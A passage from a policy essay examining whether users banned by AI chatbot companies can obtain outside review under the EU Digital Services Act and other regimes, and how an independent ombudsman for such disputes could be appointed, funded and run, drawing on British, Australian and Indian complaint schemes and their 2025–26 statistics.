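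OpenAI could invoke an exception. Under the Act, a service does not become a platform through a minor feature that, for technical reasons, cannot work without the main service, such as the comments section of an online newspaper. Custom GPTs cannot run without ChatGPT, so the question would be whether the catalogue is minor. It may be minor compared with hundreds of millions of private conversations, but it has search, rankings and editors' picks, which make it considerably more than a comments section.

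### A ban over private conversations

Even if the catalogue of GPTs is a platform, it is unclear whether OpenAI's duties as a platform cover a ban over something a user typed in private. On a broad reading they do, because OpenAI provides a platform and closed the user's account because of information the user supplied. Article 20 lists account closures among the decisions a user can challenge and doesn't require the offending information to have been public. The ban also shuts the user out of the catalogue.

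On a narrow reading, the duties apply only to the public part of the service. The Commission has made this distinction when designating services. It designated WhatsApp because of its Channels feature, PPC Land reports, and Snapchat for social networking rather than messaging, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Those decisions concerned the rules for very large services, not a user's right to appeal, so they don't settle the matter. The narrow reading fits the preamble's stated aim of avoiding "overly broad obligations". The literal text of Article 20 supports the broad reading, which seems the better argument where one account controls access to everything.

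The narrow reading would also have an odd result. X's social network includes a chatbot, Grok. X's document *Digital Services Act* tells European users that they can take an account suspension to a certified dispute body if X imposed it over information they provided to the service. Someone suspended from X over prompts to Grok could plausibly get outside review, while a ChatGPT user banned for the same prompts could not.

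### Bans that are not about content

A second, less discussed limit could exclude many AI bans. Articles 17 and 20 cover restrictions that a company imposes because information the user provided is illegal or breaks the company's terms. When a company bans someone over location, account sharing or a failed age check, it objects to who or where the user is, or how they use the account, not to anything they wrote. It seems strained for a user to argue that a passport is also information when the company has no complaint about the document itself.

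The reason a company gives for a ban can therefore affect whether an outside body can review it. Anthropic's letter to the Claude user in Georgia cited the Usage Policy. If Anthropic had sent the same letter to someone in France, it would have had difficulty arguing later that the ban was really about nationality or location and so fell outside Article 17. That argument would have been easier to make if the letter had been vaguer.

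For a user in the EU, the rules would most plausibly apply as follows.

| Dispute | Right to reasons (Article 17) | Outside dispute body (Article 21) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes a custom GPT from its public catalogue | Yes | Probably, unless the catalogue is a minor feature |
| OpenAI disables the link to a shared conversation | Yes | Doubtful while links have no public directory |
| A company closes an account over private conversations | Probably, if storing prompts is hosting | Unsettled; depends on whether the service has a public part and how far its duties reach |
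| A company closes an account over location, age or account sharing | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| A classifier blocks an answer, or the company moves the user to a weaker model | Doubtful | Very unlikely |

Classifier disputes are the least likely to qualify because the company hasn't removed anything the user stored or closed an account. If a filter blocks a biologist's questions every day, the biologist might argue that the company has suspended part of the service, which Article 17 covers. But the Act was written with posts and accounts in mind, rather than refused answers.

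### What the companies concede

OpenAI accepts that Article 20 covers some of its decisions. In its report for 2025, it tells users that they may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through internal complaints under that article, but it does not specify which ones. Article 21 covers the same decisions as Article 20, so any decision that OpenAI must let users appeal internally can also go to a dispute body.

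OpenAI's page on the Act for European users explains how to report illegal content and reach support, but neither that page nor its moderation page mentions dispute bodies. Platforms must make information about these bodies easy to find. Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* mentions them, but limits the option to Google services that the Act treats as online platforms. OpenAI may believe that ordinary ChatGPT bans fall outside the rule, but that would not explain why it doesn't tell people who publish custom GPTs about these bodies.

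Anthropic takes a narrower position, reporting that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act and that its published data leave out the rest. Its overview describes blocking illegal web links in search results and acting against accounts, which suggests that it counts web search as covered. But the overview does not list the covered features, so a banned Claude user in the EU cannot tell from it whether Anthropic thinks it owes them reasons for the ban.

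In spring 2026 the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed nine out-of-court dispute bodies. Several name the services they cover, such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, but none names ChatGPT, Claude or any other AI chatbot. One German body, Platform Control, planned to cover every "very large online platform" from May 2026, but ChatGPT's designation as a search engine would exclude it. A body certified in Hungary accepts "all types of disputes", in Hungarian, and one in Slovakia covers breaches of online platforms' terms in Slovak, Czech and English. A banned ChatGPT user could test the law by taking a complaint to either of these two. OpenAI could answer that ChatGPT isn't a platform for this purpose, and since the body cannot impose its decision, the user might need a court to decide the question.

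### Regulators, data protection and the courts

A user who cannot reach a dispute body can complain to the national regulator under Article 53 of the Act. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, lists this as a third option. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises it together with the Commission. A regulator enforces the Act and does not decide whether a particular user broke a company's rules, so this option suits a complaint that OpenAI gave no reasons better than a complaint that it judged the evidence wrongly. The regulator may also be unlikely to act. Germany's regulator acted on 1.3 per cent of the complaints it received in its first year, according to PPC Land.

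Claims under data protection law don't depend on the argument about platforms. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Where a company may make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Banned users have difficulty with both the automation and the significance requirements. A company whose staff confirm each flag will deny that the decision was solely automated, even if they spend only a minute on it. Losing a chatbot account may also not be significant enough, although a developer whose business depends on it has a much better case than someone who used it for recipes. Users can take complaints to a data protection authority or a court.

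The EU's AI Act offers less. Article 85 lets anyone report a suspected breach of that law to the authority that polices AI products, but the authority has no duty to resolve the person's own dispute. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring and credit scoring, but moderating chatbot accounts is not listed as a high-risk use.

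The courts are the remaining option. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain to sue in their local courts. The terms also commit OpenAI to act "reasonably and objectively" when it decides that a user has broken them or poses a risk. A judge could hold the company to that standard, and an ombudsman could apply it too. But few people would go to court over a subscription that costs a few hundred euros a year, and much the same problem led Denmark to appoint an ombudsman.

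A European government that wanted its own ombudsman for chatbot bans would be constrained by the Digital Services Act, which discourages extra national rules on matters it already covers. However, Article 21 allows governments to set up dispute bodies themselves, as Hungary has done. If private conversations are found to fall outside the rules for platforms, governments may have more freedom to legislate on them.

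### India and Australia

In India, under rules that the government amended in 2022, a user who disagrees with an online intermediary's grievance officer can appeal within 30 days to a Grievance Appellate Committee. The government appoints the committee's members, and the company must comply with the committee's order. On paper, this gives a banned user more than Article 21 does. But the rules apply to "intermediaries", which handle information on behalf of others, so an AI company could raise the objection that Hacker and colleagues made in Europe, that its model writes the answers itself.

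Australia's competition regulator has recommended standards for how digital platforms handle complaints, and an external ombudsman for disputes that remain unresolved. In 2025 the telecoms ombudsman offered to run such a scheme, and its policy chief, Freyja McCarthy, said that consumers were "hitting AI brick walls". Belinda Barnet, a media lecturer quoted by Dudley-Nicholson, said an ombudsman could also help people misidentified by age-verification technology. OpenAI's age checks could misidentify chatbot users in the same way.

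The telecoms ombudsman already has staff and procedures and already receives misdirected complaints, so it could probably start sooner than a new office. It would still need legislation, or the companies' agreement, to give it jurisdiction, and someone would have to define "digital platform". If the definition depended on public posts, as the EU's does, people locked out of Facebook could complain, but those locked out of ChatGPT might not be able to.

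## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the ombudsman

A law or an agreement can give an ombudsman jurisdiction over AI companies, but the office will do little for banned users if the companies control it. The British criteria of 1991 include independence from those under investigation. Independence is hard to observe directly, because an ombudsman who rarely criticises a company may be weak or may be dealing with a company that treats its users well. It is easier to check who appoints, pays and can dismiss the ombudsman.

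Six powers matter most: appointing the head, ending the head's term, setting the budget, hiring the staff, choosing what the office investigates, and deciding what it publishes. A company that holds even one of them can undo the independence the others provide. If it cannot dismiss the ombudsman, it may still be able to halve the budget, and even a well-funded ombudsman can do little about a faulty classifier if the company decides which cases to refer.

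### Parliament, regulator or industry

Sweden's ombudsman is well protected from the officials it investigates, because parliament appoints it and those officials have no say. It could also carry out inspections without waiting for complaints. An ombudsman chosen by an AI company's chief executive would be in a much weaker position, like the British Prisons Ombudsman of 2000, who was appointed by the minister in charge of prisons.

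The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles customers' disputes with banks, insurers and other financial firms. Parliament created it by statute, and it operates as a not-for-profit company. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how the firms behave, appoints the board, and the Treasury must approve the choice of chair, according to the service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). A chair's first term can last up to five years and another director's up to three, and none can serve more than ten years in all. The FCA also approves the budget and collects a compulsory levy from the firms, so no bank can remove the chair or cut off the service's funding.

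These protections depend on how the regulator uses its powers. In October 2025, after a search for a permanent chair had failed, Liam Coleman left the FCA's board to become the service's interim chair for one year. A chair on such a short term who hopes to stay has a reason to please whoever decides on renewal, however long the maximum term is.

Oversight by the regulator, the FCA, has also helped hold the service to account. The chief executive, Abby Thomas, left abruptly in February 2025. City AM's *Treasury reforms to banks ombudsman threaten independence, MPs warn* describes her departure as part of a leadership crisis. The service's chair at the time could not answer some of the questions MPs asked. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, recalled that the FCA had supplied a detailed account of what happened. An ombudsman needs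 protection from interference, but someone outside the office must also be able to find out when it is badly run.

The Australian telecoms ombudsman looks more exposed, because it is a company whose members are the phone and internet providers it judges. But membership is compulsory, so a provider that dislikes a decision cannot leave, unlike the insurers in Britain's early voluntary scheme. The Australian office also chooses some of its own work, through its systemic investigations. Who sits on its board matters a great deal, because if the member firms controlled the board, they would set the budget of the office that judges them.

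The Digital Services Act requires Europe's dispute settlement bodies to be financially independent of the platforms and forbids them to tie their reviewers' pay to the outcome of a case. A body's certificate lasts up to five years, and the national regulator can withdraw it. As written, these rules are good safeguards for an individual decision, but the bodies only settle disputes that users bring, so they cannot open a systemic investigation into a classifier.

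Platforms can also keep cases away from dispute bodies. In the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), ten of these bodies complain that platforms refuse to take part in some disputes, often with a template reply. The platforms usually argue that they acted against a user's behaviour, not against information the user shared. The network says thousands of cases have been lost to this argument. It accepts that some bans fall outside the Act, including those for logging in from blocked devices or flagged infrastructure, but does not accept this for bans over repeated posts that break the rules. An AI company that bans people over "suspicious signals" could make the same argument, and a dispute body would need details of the signals to check it.

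### What case fees encourage

The Financial Ombudsman Service had revenue of £211.7 million in 2025/26. About a third came from levies, which firms pay whether or not anyone complains about them, and almost all the rest came from case fees. The fee for most firms is £650 for each case after the first three in a year, and seven in ten of the firms that customers complained about paid no case fees.

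A firm that would have to pay the £650 fee has a strong reason to settle before a complaint reaches the service. Suppose a customer wants £200 and the firm thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If it fights, it can expect to pay £670, which is the fee plus a one-in-ten chance of paying the £200. Paying the customer at once would save it £470. The fee therefore discourages firms from turning away customers with good claims, but it also makes paying a small claim cheaper than defeating it.

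The largest firms have less financial reason to settle any particular dispute. Eight groups, including Lloyds, Barclays and HSBC, pay in advance according to the number of cases the Financial Ombudsman Service expects to resolve for them. The service adjusts the bill only if the actual number differs by more than 5 per cent, so within that range one more complaint costs the group nothing extra that year. This arrangement also gives the ombudsman a steadier income.

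Claims companies also respond to fees. They can take a share of a customer's compensation, and until April 2025 they could send complaints to the service free while the firm paid. In 2023 the government proposed a power to charge them (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill Debate*, 2023). After the charges began, the share of cases from professional representatives fell from 50 to 18 per cent. The service also noticed that representatives withdrew or abandoned fewer cases, which suggests that some of the earlier ones had been weak. But complaints about car-finance commission and unaffordable lending fell by about two-thirds in the same year, so the charges may explain only part of the change.

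A fee for every case would be a cruder incentive for an AI company than for a bank, because a bank loses money when it gives in to a weak claim, while an AI company can restore an account at almost no immediate cost. The company could avoid the fee by restoring every disputed account, including some that belong to scammers or dangerous people. The fee might correct the companies' tendency to ban users of cheap subscriptions in doubtful cases, but avoiding it would be a bad reason to restore an account flagged over planned violence.

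Case fees also make an ombudsman's income less secure. In 2025/26 the service resolved about 46,000 fewer cases than budgeted involving firms outside the eight groups, partly because legal uncertainty held up the car-finance disputes. Its income from standard case fees was £29 million below budget, even though it had already paid staff to prepare many of the delayed cases. It had planned a deficit of £40.5 million and ran one of £53.4 million. It had enough reserves to cover the loss, but a new office without reserves might have been tempted to rush through easy cases and leave the hard ones.

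### Who brings in the business

An ombudsman paid by the case earns more when more people complain, and people are more likely to complain if they expect to win. Critics can therefore argue that it profits from deciding for the user. The Financial Ombudsman Service is less open to this criticism because it charges the same fee whichever side wins, and customers can't take their complaints to a rival ombudsman. But a reputation for deciding against customers would still reduce its income over time.

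The argument applies more strongly to Europe's dispute bodies, because the user picks one and the platform pays most of the cost. A body that often decides for users should attract more of them. But a body also has reasons not to favor users too much. The regulator can withdraw its certificate, and its decisions aren't binding, so a platform can ignore any it considers absurd. These incentives don't show that any body is biased. To find out, a regulator could send similar disputes to different bodies at random and compare the results.

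The bodies' financial interest is easier to see in the argument over jurisdiction. The ODS Network's aims include a stable financial foundation for its members, and a broad reading of the Act would bring them more cases. A narrow reading would save the platforms money. Each side favours the reading that benefits it financially, so a regulator or court should decide between them based on the wording of the law.

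If companies chose the ombudsman, the bias would probably favor the companies instead. A company with a choice of three bodies could move its business after a few expensive defeats, and each body would know this without being threatened. Users would find the bias hard to notice, because most of them bring one case in their lives and never see the others. Hillier made a similar point about banking, saying that customers know their own dispute while the institutions have the best overall picture.

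Fees can also penalize bad decisions. The law professor Martin Husovec and his co-author Lenka Fiala tested a scheme in which a platform that lost a dispute had to pay the user's costs and an additional fee. They found evidence that the scheme could improve platforms' decisions, but the fee they tested was fairly high. The Digital Services Act limits a dispute settlement body's fees to the body's own costs, which may be too little to make a large company change its classifier.

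### An advocate inside the institution

A user advocate is not expected to be neutral, so it raises a different problem. The best-known example is the Taxpayer Advocate Service, inside the US tax agency. An advocate inside an AI company could talk to the engineers, see internal records and get a mistaken ban lifted without a formal case, but it would depend on the company for its budget, staff and access.

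Such an advocate would need protection mainly from its employer. The company could agree not to dismiss the advocate without an outside body's consent, and to let the advocate publish reports without executives' approval. Without these promises, the office would in effect be a second customer-service team. Even with them, it could not replace an ombudsman, because the company would still decide every case in which it disagreed with the advocate.

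### The British reforms of 2026

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a recent test of how well a statute protects an ombudsman when the industry it oversees wants change. By law, the service must decide each case by what is, in the ombudsman's opinion, fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, so a bank can lose even if it followed the Financial Conduct Authority's rules. HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) explains that firms complained this made decisions unpredictable, and that the government agreed to change the test. The Bill to do so went to the House of Lords in May. The law firm Simmons & Simmons summarises its main provisions in *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026).

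| Power | Before the reforms | Under the government's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the chair | FCA appoints, Treasury approves | Treasury appoints |
| Choosing the Chief Ombudsman | The service's board appoints | The board appoints, Treasury approves |
| Deciding cases | A panel of ombudsmen | One Financial Ombudsman, who can delegate to staff |
| Standard for decisions | What the ombudsman considers fair and reasonable | A firm that complied with the relevant FCA rules has acted fairly |
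| Interpreting an unclear FCA rule | The ombudsman | The FCA, at the ombudsman's request |
| Timing of decisions | Mostly the ombudsman | The FCA can order a pause |

The minister in charge, Lord Stockwood, argued that in a "small but significant minority of cases" the service was acting as a "quasi-regulator". According to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 contributions to the Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] 2026-27* (2026), an ombudsman is supposed to settle one dispute, but firms treat the decision as a minimum standard for all their customers. In effect, the ombudsman makes a rule for the industry without the consultation a regulator would have to hold. The Conservative opposition welcomed the changes to the service. So did BIBA, the insurance brokers' trade body, in *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026), arguing that the Bill as a whole would make regulation more predictable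 and proportionate.

Most of the 601 responses to the government's consultation also supported closer alignment with the FCA's rules. Some consumer groups doubted that the old test had caused enough trouble to justify a new one. The Ombudsman Association, which represents ombudsman schemes, objected that decisions based on fairness are fundamental to their model. Lord Sikka, a critic of the Bill, also objected in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate* that firms would win if they had "ticked the right boxes".

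The two sides also disagree about how many customers would lose. James Dipple-Johnstone, the Chief Ombudsman, told MPs in March that there might be "the occasional case" but no significant number. The Centre for Responsible Credit's *The Financial Services Bill: Don't Let Irresponsible Lenders Off the Hook* points to a larger effect. The centre reviewed 250 ombudsman decisions on credit cards for people with poor credit records. The service had found for the borrower in about a third, and in many of those the lender had followed the required processes.

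Both could be right, depending on which rules count. Some FCA rules prescribe a process, while others state broad aims, such as good outcomes for customers. A lender might satisfy the first kind and still fall short of the second. The government wants a power to exclude particular rules from the new test or treat them differently, and HM Treasury mentions the broad ones as candidates. The customers' prospects therefore depend partly on what the Treasury decides later.

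Lord Sharkey, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a compromise that would have required the ombudsman to take the law, the FCA's rules and good industry practice into account without being bound by them. The Lords rejected it on 7 September by 144 votes to 59. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) lists no Conservative peer voting on either side. Sharkey had also tabled a proposal for an independent review of the evidence that the service had acted as a quasi-regulator (UK Parliament, *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report*, 2026). This was reasonable, since much of the government's case depends on that claim.

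The government's new power to appoint the chair caused a separate argument. The consultation had not included it as an option, as Hillier complained in the Treasury Committee's *Proposed changes to the process for appointing the Chair* (2026). The government argues that a more powerful Chief Ombudsman needs a strong board, and that it already appoints the head of the FCA. Hillier's committee asked for a veto over the chair's appointment and dismissal, like the one it has over the leadership of Britain's budget watchdog. She reminded the service's leaders that ministers had removed the competition authority's chair the year before, in her view for doing too little to promote growth.

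Coleman told the committee that ministers had given no directions and that the service would still judge each case on its merits. There is no evidence of interference in any decision. But the chair, the chief executive and the Chief Ombudsman all held interim appointments when the government settled its plans, which may have made it harder for them to object. Coleman (2026) told MPs that FCA and Treasury officials took part in the interviews when the service made the two executives permanent in July. Parliament had not yet given the Treasury a role in choosing the Chief Ombudsman.

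The reforms were only a partial victory for the banks. Many firms wanted a right to appeal against the ombudsman's decisions, but the government refused because appeals would make the service slow and expensive. It also dropped the idea of making the service a subsidiary of the FCA, which both industry and consumer groups had opposed. The banks still cannot appoint or dismiss anyone, but the industry did obtain a change in the law on which the ombudsman's decisions rest. A statute can protect an ombudsman from the firms, but it offers much less protection from a government that the firms have persuaded to change the law.

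The new test would do more damage at an AI company than in British banking, where a public regulator sets the rules that protect a compliant firm. AI companies write their own usage policies. If an ombudsman had to decide for any company that had followed its own policy, users could challenge a decision only when the company had misapplied its rules, even if the rules themselves were unfair.

### An arrangement for a few very large companies

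The Financial Ombudsman Service received complaints about 3,322 businesses in 2025/26. Case fees from Lloyds, the largest payer among the eight groups, made up roughly 7 per cent of the service's revenue. A scheme for AI companies might have three or four important members, one of which could easily account for half the budget. Everyone working at the scheme would know that it would collapse if that company left.

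The best protection against this is a compulsory levy, collected by a regulator and fixed for several years at a time. It should depend on a company's revenue or number of users, because charging for each ban would penalise a company for removing thousands of fake accounts.

Companies should still pay something for their mistakes, and this could be a fee owed only when the ombudsman decides for the user. If the fee were £650, a company with a 90 per cent chance of winning would expect to pay £65, so the fee would give it little reason to restore an account it believed to be dangerous. The money should be used to reduce the next year's levy for all members, so that the ombudsman gains nothing by deciding against a company.

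There should be a single ombudsman, or several with cases assigned at random, so that no company can choose who hears its cases. A public body could appoint the head for one fixed, non-renewable term, and parliament could veto the appointment or dismissal. The veto matters because governments have their own interests in who can use AI, and some are large customers of the companies. The ombudsman should hire its own staff, investigate systemic problems without waiting for a complaint, and publish its findings without the company's permission, leaving out details that would help people evade a classifier.

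All this requires legislation, but companies that wanted to start sooner could pay several years' funding into a trust they could not withdraw from and let independent trustees appoint the ombudsman. That would protect the office from retaliation over any one decision, but only until the money ran out and the companies had to decide whether to pay again.

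## How complaints are filtered and what each case costs

How much an ombudsman spends depends mainly on how many complaints reach its investigators, so ombudsmen try to settle or turn away most complaints before that stage. A customer normally has to complain to the company first and wait for an answer or for a deadline to pass. The ombudsman's staff then check whether they can take the complaint, and some schemes send it back to the company for another chance to resolve it. If the complaint is still unresolved, an investigator looks at the evidence and suggests an outcome. An ombudsman makes a formal decision only if one side rejects the suggestion.

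### Complaining to the company

A deadline stops a company from blocking a complaint by ignoring it. In India, banks and other financial firms have 30 days to reply, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report of Ombudsman Scheme, 2024-25*. If the firm doesn't reply in time, or the reply is unsatisfactory, the customer can go to the central bank's ombudsman. A 30-day limit would have made little difference to Amy's father, whose appeal Anthropic refused within three to four weeks, but it would help a user whose appeal never got an answer.

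Most complaints stay with the company. Australian phone and internet providers received 748,501 complaints in the year to June 2026, and the telecoms ombudsman received 6.9 for every 100 made to providers, according to Telecompaper's *Telco complaints fall 10.8% but TIO referrals remain elevated*. This escalation rate was 6.1 per cent two years earlier. When it reached 6.6 per cent in 2024–25, a member of the telecoms regulator criticised providers for leaving the ombudsman "too much of the heavy lifting", according to ACMA's *More telco customers turning to Ombudsman for complaint resolution* (2025).

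A company can have a high escalation rate without treating its customers badly. ACMA calculates the rate by dividing complaints to the ombudsman by complaints to the provider, without following individual customers. In April to June 2026, the rate was 4.1 per cent for Optus, a large phone company, and 55.9 per cent for Starlink, which sells satellite internet. But Optus received 66 complaints per 10,000 services and Starlink only two. Multiplying these figures gives about 2.7 ombudsman complaints per 10,000 services for Optus and 1.1 for Starlink, so Optus customers went to the ombudsman more than twice as often. A year earlier, the rate for Skymesh, a small provider, was 115 per cent because the ombudsman received more complaints about the company than the company itself did.

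### Checking eligibility and sending complaints back

Australia's Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman had 162,885 contacts from the public in 2025–26 and recorded 53,834 complaints, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26*. Some contacts were presumably questions or repeat calls, and others concerned matters outside its remit. InDaily Queensland's *Mobile complaints surge over callers being cut off from emergency services* (2026) reports that in 2025 the ombudsman received more than 700 complaints about digital platforms, which it was not equipped to handle. Someone still has to read these complaints and direct the senders elsewhere.

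The office refers new complaints to the provider before investigating. In 2025–26, 14,953 people came back after that referral. That equals 28 per cent of the complaints the office received and about 2 per cent of those customers made to providers, so investigators handle only a small fraction of the industry's disputes.

Referral back also works on disputes about larger sums. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), the country's ombudsman for banks and insurers, handled more than 10,000 scam complaints in 2023–24 and resolved 67 per cent of them at the referral stage (AFCA 2024). A company may look harder at a complaint once an ombudsman is involved, particularly if the next stage carries a fee. But the extra stages take time. Telstra, Australia's largest phone company, resolved direct complaints in 8 days on average in the third quarter of 2025, while complaints that went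 through the ombudsman took another 46 days, according to Telstra's *Complaints handling reporting*.

A customer may not come back because the provider fixed the problem, or because they accepted a poor offer, switched to a competitor or ran out of patience, so not returning doesn't prove that the result was fair. People who struggle with forms and phone calls may be the most likely to give up, even when they have a good case. The ombudsman could call a random sample of the people who didn't return and ask what happened.

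### Investigation and decision

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service received about two-thirds as many cases as enquiries in 2025/26. An investigator gives an initial assessment of each case that goes ahead, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The figures below come from the service's annual report, except for the shares of cases decided for the user and of cases withdrawn or abandoned, which come from its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

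| Year to 31 March | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| New enquiries | 449,933 | 316,675 |
| New cases | 305,918 | 214,872 |
| Cases resolved | 227,445 | 224,261 |
| Decided for the user | 34% | 30% |
| Withdrawn or abandoned | 35% | 18% |
| Resolved within three months, excluding car-finance commission | 42% | 46% |
| Average cost per case | £1,029 | £1,174 |
| Cases waiting at year end | 163,393 | 157,990 |

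The service had an average of 2,491 full-time-equivalent employees and 642 contractors in 2025/26. It resolved about 72 cases per worker, or one every three working days. This average includes everyone from ombudsmen to IT staff, so an individual investigator would have handled more.

An average case costs £1,174, several times the yearly price of an ordinary chatbot subscription. This figure is the service's running costs divided by the number of cases it resolved, including those that customers dropped, so a full investigation must cost more. The average also depends heavily on how many cases the service resolves. In 2025/26 it spent less than it had budgeted, but it resolved fewer than the 270,000 cases it had planned. If it had resolved all 270,000 for the same money, the average would have been about £975.

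Better filtering can also make an ombudsman look less efficient. Customers and their representatives dropped far fewer cases in 2025/26, so the service had fewer quick closures to bring down its average cost per case. If the percentages in the table apply to all the cases it closed, and dropped cases cost nothing, the average cost of the remaining cases would have fallen from about £1,580 to £1,430, even though the published average rose by 14 per cent. The real change is uncertain because dropped cases do cost something.

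The service resolved 77 per cent of cases within six months, excluding complaints about car-finance commission. Its annual report gives two figures for the previous year, 72 per cent in the summary and 83 per cent in the detailed table, so it is unclear whether the service became faster or slower. The higher figure fits better with the service's explanation that it received fewer easy cases and that customers asked for an ombudsman's decision more often.

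The 77 per cent leaves out many of the people who waited longest. At the end of March 2026, 92,956 of the service's 157,990 open cases, mostly about car-finance commission, were on hold because of unresolved legal and regulatory questions. The service also excludes these cases from its count of complaints more than a year old, which it reported as 1,883. The exclusions are reasonable for judging how well the staff work, but they mean the figures don't show how long customers with blocked cases wait.

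The service is trying to reduce the work in each case. In September 2025 it introduced "decision frameworks", sets of questions that guide caseworkers through common disputes, beginning with investment scams, faulty card purchases and unaffordable credit-card lending. Staff say they now handle such cases faster and more confidently. The service also proposed a registration stage, so that cases would go to an investigator only once they were ready. Both measures suit similar disputes but would do little to shorten unusual ones.

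### Surges and bulk filing

Ombudsmen have little control over how many people complain. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service reports that it received 388,392 complaints in 2018/19, during the scandal over payment protection insurance, and that its 2024/25 total was the highest since then. Complaints about motor finance and unaffordable lending drove much of the later surge.

Professional representatives make surges larger. When a claims company finds an argument that might work against a lender, it can file the same complaint for thousands of customers at little extra cost, while the ombudsman has to open a case for each. In 2024/25 the service received 71,682 complaints about irresponsible and unaffordable lending, the vast majority from professional representatives. Representatives or customers withdrew or abandoned almost half of them. Once representatives had to pay, such complaints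 fell to 24,975, and fewer than 29 per cent of those came through a representative.

The fall in professionals' share of cases, from 50 to 18 per cent, probably understates the drop in bulk filing. Until July 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service could not reliably separate professionals from relatives and friends who helped with a complaint. Its quarterly data suggest that it counted all 30,800 represented cases from April to June 2025 as professional when calculating the 18 per cent. Many of those cases also arrived under transitional arrangements for the new charge. Professionals brought about 5 per cent of cases in the following nine months, and 3 per cent in April to June 2026.

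The FCA probably contributed to the drop too. In March 2025 it announced plans to consult on a compensation scheme for car-finance customers, and the service received 48,968 fewer complaints about car-finance commission that year. Customers had less reason to pay a representative to pursue a claim that a scheme might soon settle.

It is also hard to tell whether the charge kept out mainly weak cases. If it had, the service would probably have decided a larger share of the remaining cases for the user, but that share fell from 34 to 30 per cent. The mix of cases also changed. In April to June 2026 the share was only 26 per cent, because the service was closing car-finance cases that failed for reasons such as the customer having paid no interest. Excluding complaints about car-finance commission, it was 30 per cent. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the charge deterred people with good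 claims, though the charge may have done so.

A surge in complaints can be much harder for a small office to handle. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, received more than 14,000 new complaints in 2025/26, up 37 per cent, and resolved 8,199, according to its *Office for Legal Complaints publishes 2025/26 Annual Report and Accounts*. It had resolved slightly more the year before. The Law Gazette reports that it settled 27.8 per cent of its simplest complaints within 325 days, against a target of 80 per cent. An appeal that takes most of a year may be of little use to someone who has lost an account they need for work.

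### Complaints written with AI

Chatbots have made it easier for customers to produce long complaints. In a submission to a regulator's review of AI, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35 per cent of customers' replies to its initial assessments. The estimate comes from a small sample, and the service did not say how it recognised AI-written text. AI made some replies clearer and better organised. Others were very long or cited laws and earlier decisions that did not exist, and caseworkers had to spend time checking them.

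The use of AI may also bring more cases to the most expensive stage, an ombudsman's final decision. The service found that in some types of case, people who relied heavily on AI took more entrenched positions and asked for a final decision more often. Some also made mistaken complaints about the service itself. Professional representatives have sent submissions of about 200 pages in reply to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. At two minutes a page, reading a 200-page submission would take almost seven hours.

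The same tools help people who would otherwise struggle to complain. *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026), a blog post by the service's chief operating officer, mentions people with neurodevelopmental conditions and those who have difficulty with language or literacy. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells public agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. Rejecting any complaint that looked machine-written would hurt these users, and staff might also mistake a person's formal writing for a chatbot's. It would be better to ask for a short description of what happened. Ireland's Office of the Ombudsman, which handles complaints about public services, considers this the most useful information a complainant can give (*Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence*).

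AI may have increased the number of complaints, but this is less certain. The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 per cent from 2,264. The office believes that AI tools contributed by suggesting it to people who asked for help (European Ombudsman, 2026). Its inquiries rose by only 19 per cent, from 415 to 492, so a smaller share of complaints led to an inquiry. Chatbots may have sent the office many people it could not help.

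At other offices, AI is one of several plausible causes of rising complaints. AFCA received a record 119,949 complaints in 2025–26, over 19 per cent more than the year before. It told Capital Brief that people were using AI more to lodge complaints, sometimes with irrelevant or inaccurate text (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*). But it linked the record to the cost of living and economic uncertainty (SMS Magazine, *AFCA complaints hit new record*, 2026). Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman were more than 50 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) cites new rights for tenants and greater awareness as well as AI. Complaints to the British financial ombudsman and the Australian telecoms ombudsman fell in 2025/26, which suggests that AI isn't the main influence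 everywhere.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examines the same problem across government. It covers 84 surges in 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI, including a 55 per cent rise in cases at some German social courts. The method cannot show that AI caused any of the surges, but it helps separate a rise in the number of requests from a rise in their length or complexity. Limiting how many complaints a person can file helps with numbers, but not with one complaint that runs to hundreds of pages. According to the paper, fees are quick to introduce but often keep out people who need the service. The British charge partly avoids this, because customers who complain for themselves still pay nothing.

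### Schemes with more than a million complaints

India's central bank received 1,334,244 complaints for its ombudsman scheme in the year to March 2025. Its staff and software stopped most of them before they reached an ombudsman's office.

- A central processing centre closed 776,336, or 58 per cent, because they were not valid complaints under the scheme.
- The online portal closed another 245,459, or 18 per cent, automatically. The reasons included duplicates, disputes already before a court and customers who had not yet complained to the firm.
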